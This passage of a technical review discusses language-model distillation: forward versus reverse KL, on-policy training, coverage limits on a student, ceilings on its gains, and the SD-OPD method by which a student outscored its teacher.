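$$\text{forward: } \pi_\theta(v) - p_T(v), \qquad \text{reverse: } \pi_\theta(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{p_T(v)} - \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, p_T)\right].$$

If a position has two possible tokens, and the teacher gives the first a probability of 90% while the student gives it 0.1%, the forward KL gradient is about −0.90, a strong push towards the teacher's token. The reverse KL gradient is about −0.009, a hundred times weaker, because it is multiplied by the student's probability for that token. The student therefore learns slowly with reverse KL on teacher-written text, which contains more tokens to which the student gives a low probability than student-written text does.

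Training students on their own answers (on-policy data) did help on harder versions of the arithmetic task, with either objective, but the advantage didn't reliably survive later reinforcement learning. Forward KL gave larger gains in pass@k. Forgetting of other abilities depended mainly on the learning rate, although people often blame off-policy data. Scores on other benchmarks fell by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and by 11 to 14 at the higher one, regardless of where the answers came from.

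These results don't transfer directly to SFT on saved traces. Even when the teacher wrote the answers, the student in these experiments was trained on the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position. A developer who has only the teacher's text gets one sampled token per position.

*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026), also from September, works out what forward and reverse KL aim for when a student has several teachers. Forward KL leads to the ordinary average of the teachers' probabilities, and reverse KL leads to their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one. For example, if there are ten possible answers, an expert might give the right one 99.1% of the time and each of the others 0.1%, while a second teacher picks at random. The ordinary average then puts about 55% on the right answer, and the rescaled geometric mean puts about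 78% on it.

| Second teacher | Right answer under forward KL | Right answer under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 55% | 78% |
| Gives the right answer one time in a million | 50% | 1% |

Reverse KL keeps more of the expert's knowledge when the other teacher's predictions are uninformative, but one teacher that puts almost all its probability on a wrong answer can rule out the right one. In long answers, the geometric mean also favours openings that the teachers would continue in the same way, so it can give a wrong opening a higher probability than a right one that the teachers would finish in different words.

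The result also applies to a single teacher when training penalizes moving away from the starting student, because that student acts as a second teacher. As in RLHF, reverse KL then leaves little probability on answers that the starting student almost never gave, a limitation that forward KL does not have.

### When the student can't represent the teacher

In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (June 2026), Zhang, Gai and colleagues proposed a different reason to train on the student's answers. A teacher is *realizable* if some setting of the student's parameters would reproduce it exactly. A teacher several hundred times larger than the student presumably isn't.

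The first experiment tested the realizable case, in which the student can represent the teacher. A small model was trained by reinforcement learning, and the original version of that model was then trained to imitate it. SFT matched the teacher on arithmetic puzzles, GSM8K and harder mathematics, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster than SFT. If compounding errors were a serious problem for reasoning, they should have appeared here too.

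SFT fell well short when the training answers came from elsewhere. On GSM8K they came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which solves over 95% of the problems. Capacity may not fully explain this contrast. A model that has just been through reinforcement learning is close to its own starting point, so the style of its answers would also make them easy to learn from. The experiment didn't include on-policy distillation from the stronger teachers, so it doesn't show that this alternative would have succeeded.

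The theory covers that case. Zhang and colleagues use a setting in which each prompt has three answers:

- The first is correct, but too difficult for the student ever to produce.
- Of the other two, which the student can produce, one is correct and one is wrong.

The teacher gives the difficult answer 99.9% of the time, the easier correct answer 0.1% of the time, and the easy wrong answer never. A student trained on the teacher's answers sees almost nothing but the difficult one, which it can't use. Even after 1,000 samples for the same prompt, there is a 37% chance that the easier correct answer hasn't appeared. A student that writes its own answers can try both easy ones in two attempts and compare the teacher's probabilities for them, 0.1% and zero. This difference doesn't depend on length and would appear even with one-token answers.

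The general statement uses a coverage coefficient, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy the student could represent:

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{p_T(y \mid x)}.$$

In the example, $C = 1/0.001 = 1{,}000$. Any method that learns only from $N$ sampled answers has, on some problems, an expected accuracy shortfall at least of order $\min\{1,\, C \log|\Pi| / N\}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the student can represent. When $C$ is in the thousands, even a large dataset can leave a large shortfall.

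Piskorz and colleagues found no advantage in training a student on its own answers, even though their 1-billion-parameter student presumably couldn't represent its 8-billion-parameter teacher either. This apparent conflict probably arises because their off-policy student saw the teacher's full probabilities. In the three-answer example, those would reveal the useful answer even if it was never sampled. In a long trace, they reveal only alternatives one token away from what the teacher wrote, but that may have been enough on these tasks.

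Training on the student's own answers doesn't always help a student that cannot reproduce the teacher's distribution, because the teacher's preferences have to point towards answers that are good *for that student*. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with answers as points on a plane, where any point above the horizontal axis is correct. The teacher's answers are centred two units up and two to the left. A student whose answers can only be centred on the vertical axis ends up two units up and is correct 97.7% of the time. Another student's answers can only be centred on a diagonal that rises to the right. The closest it can get to the teacher is the origin, where it is correct half the time, although it would do far better further up the diagonal, away from the teacher. Forward KL would lead to the same two points, so this limit applies to imitation in general.

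In real models, a student can differ greatly from its teacher and lose little accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from it. The share of answers containing "wait" differed by 29 percentage points, but accuracy on two years of AIME problems differed by only 5.5 points. The choice of teacher also matters. On-policy distillation raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's score from 25.0% to 32.8% with one 7-billion-parameter teacher, but only to 27.1% with another.

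### Two ceilings

*Solving Without Stopping* (September 2026) measured how much on-policy distillation can improve a small student. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, and the students were Qwen3 models with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. Some students answered directly, while others reasoned at length first, in a format they had learned through SFT. The table shows averages over three mathematics benchmarks, and "many attempts" means 32 or 48 per problem.

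| Student | One attempt, before | Many attempts, before | One attempt, after | Teacher, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct | 42.7% | 73.6% | 54.9% | 59.5% |
| 1.7B, direct | 29.4% | 64.6% | 44.0% | 59.5% |
| 0.6B, direct | 4.8% | 51.2% | 32.8% | 59.5% |
| 4B, reasoning | 53.2% | 76.8% | 65.1% | 85.7% |
| 1.7B, reasoning | 35.8% | 66.4% | 39.2% | 85.7% |
| 0.6B, reasoning | 23.8% | 59.1% | 29.4% | 85.7% |

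The paper describes two limits on a trained student's accuracy. The first is the teacher's accuracy, and smaller students stay further below it, as expected if capacity limits them. The second is the share of problems the student could already solve before training when given many attempts. In all 27 combinations of model size, training route and benchmark, the trained student's accuracy on one attempt was below that share.

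The second ceiling is weaker than it sounds, because to reach it a student would have to solve, every time, each problem it had ever solved by luck. It would also be higher if the study had drawn more samples. The breakdown by problem is more informative. Nearly all the improvement came from problems that the student could already solve occasionally. Problems that it never solved beforehand supplied at most an eighth of the gain, though they made up between 23% and 60% of the benchmark average.

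An exception was AIME 2026, the hardest benchmark, where the share of problems that the 4B reasoning student could solve within 48 attempts rose from 40% to 70%. A student can therefore sometimes exceed the support ceiling, at least when it is not much smaller than its teacher.

The reasoning students gained less partly because they finished fewer of their answers during training. Within the first ten training steps, the share of training answers in which the student ended its reasoning fell from 58% to 11% for the 0.6B student and from 62% to 21% for the 4B student. The teacher can only score what the student writes. Where a student stopped, the teacher usually also rated stopping as likely. But along a typical answer that ran to the length limit, the teacher's probability of stopping never rose above about one in ten million, so nothing pushed the student to finish.

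Training mainly kept the stops that followed a correct answer. Before training, about half of the 4B student's stops followed a correct answer, but only 4% of the 0.6B student's did, so there was almost nothing to keep in the smallest student. This is a coverage problem like those that limit reinforcement learning, because a good behavior that rarely appears in the student's answers gets little reinforcement, even if the teacher has it.

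If the gains come from problems within the student's reach, the choice of prompts should matter more than their number. *Ask to Distill* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a single question can recover much of the benefit of a large question bank. The researchers trained a copy of the student to write questions on which the student and teacher disagree but the teacher's preferred tokens are still among the student's leading candidates. Training on these questions raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 25.7% to 46.2%, compared with 43.0% after training on real questions. The teacher scored 48.4%.

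The student and the student trained on real questions both outscored the teacher on two of the six benchmarks, including by about 14 points on AMC23, a set of competition problems. Plain on-policy distillation trains a student to match its teacher, so something else must explain these gains, such as abilities the student gained in its own earlier training.

### A student that passed its teacher

In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (November 2026), Fang, Zhong and colleagues present a method that deliberately uses those earlier abilities. They trained Qwen3-8B with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

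| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 37.0% |
| On-policy distillation | 65.7% |
| ExOPD | 67.0% |
| SD-OPD, the new method | 76.1% |
| Teacher | 73.8% |

*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), an earlier attempt to train a student to outperform its teacher, introduced ExOPD. This method compares the teacher with a reference model, such as the student before distillation, and trains the student to move beyond the teacher in the direction of that difference.

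The extra signal in SD-OPD is the difference between the student and its own base model, the version from before any post-training. For each token in the student's answer, the method computes how much more likely the current student is to write it than the base model was. This number sets the size of the update. The teacher only decides whether the update happens, by agreeing or disagreeing about its direction. In symbols,

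$$A = \mathbf{1}[A_S\, A_T > 0]\; A_S,$$

where $A_S$ compares the student with its base and $A_T$ compares the teacher with the student, each measured relative to the average at that position.

Leaving out that averaging, suppose the base model gave a token 10%, the student gives it 30% and the teacher gives it 50%. Ordinary on-policy distillation would raise the token with strength $\log(0.5/0.3) \approx 0.51$, and SD-OPD would raise it with strength $\log(0.3/0.1) \approx 1.10$. If the teacher gives the token only 20%, ordinary distillation pulls the student back down, while SD-OPD does nothing, so the student can move past the teacher and stay there. The weak preference pairs discussed earlier let a student exceed its data in a similar way, by using the difference between two models as a direction for training.

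Fang and colleagues justify the design by measuring the gap between teacher and student, which was 3.5 times as large per token for style as for mathematical content. Ordinary distillation therefore uses part of the update to copy the teacher's style. But mathematical tokens were about eight times as common, so in total they still received roughly twice as much of the update as style tokens. Avoiding wasted updates on style probably doesn't explain all of the 10-point gain.

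Both parts of the signal were necessary in tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter student. Without the teacher's veto, the student collapsed into answers of 5 to 13 tokens and scored zero on everything. When $A_S$ used the initial student instead of the current one, the average score fell from 52.6% to 34.5%, below ordinary distillation at 42.9%, so the method needs to follow the student as it learns. The method also made the student's choices more concentrated, with about half the entropy of the alternatives early in training. This may have removed scattered errors, much as a low temperature did for the chess models that outplayed their sources.

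The student narrowly beat the teacher on the reported average. However, four of the six benchmarks have only 30 problems each, and the student scored below the teacher on AIME 2026 and MATH-500. In the other four pairings of teacher and student, SD-OPD beat ordinary distillation by 8 to 10 points but still scored below the teacher.

The student had also learned from a better teacher before this experiment. Qwen3-8B can answer directly or reason at length first, and Fang and colleagues trained and tested it in the direct mode, where it started at 26.5% on AIME 2024. According to the Qwen3 report, the same model already scored 76.0% in its reasoning mode, thanks to distillation from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B. After SD-OPD, it scored 80.4% in the direct mode, with much longer answers than before.

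The comparison with the base model picks up the effects of that earlier distillation. In the 1.7B student, the words it favoured included "suppose", "maybe" and "strategy", which are typical of long reasoning. Some of the gain may therefore come from reasoning ability that the student had learned from stronger teachers but had not used in this mode. That can't explain the whole gain, because a signal fixed at the start of training did so badly. Repeating the experiment with a student that had never learned from a model stronger than its new teacher would show how much of the gain remains.
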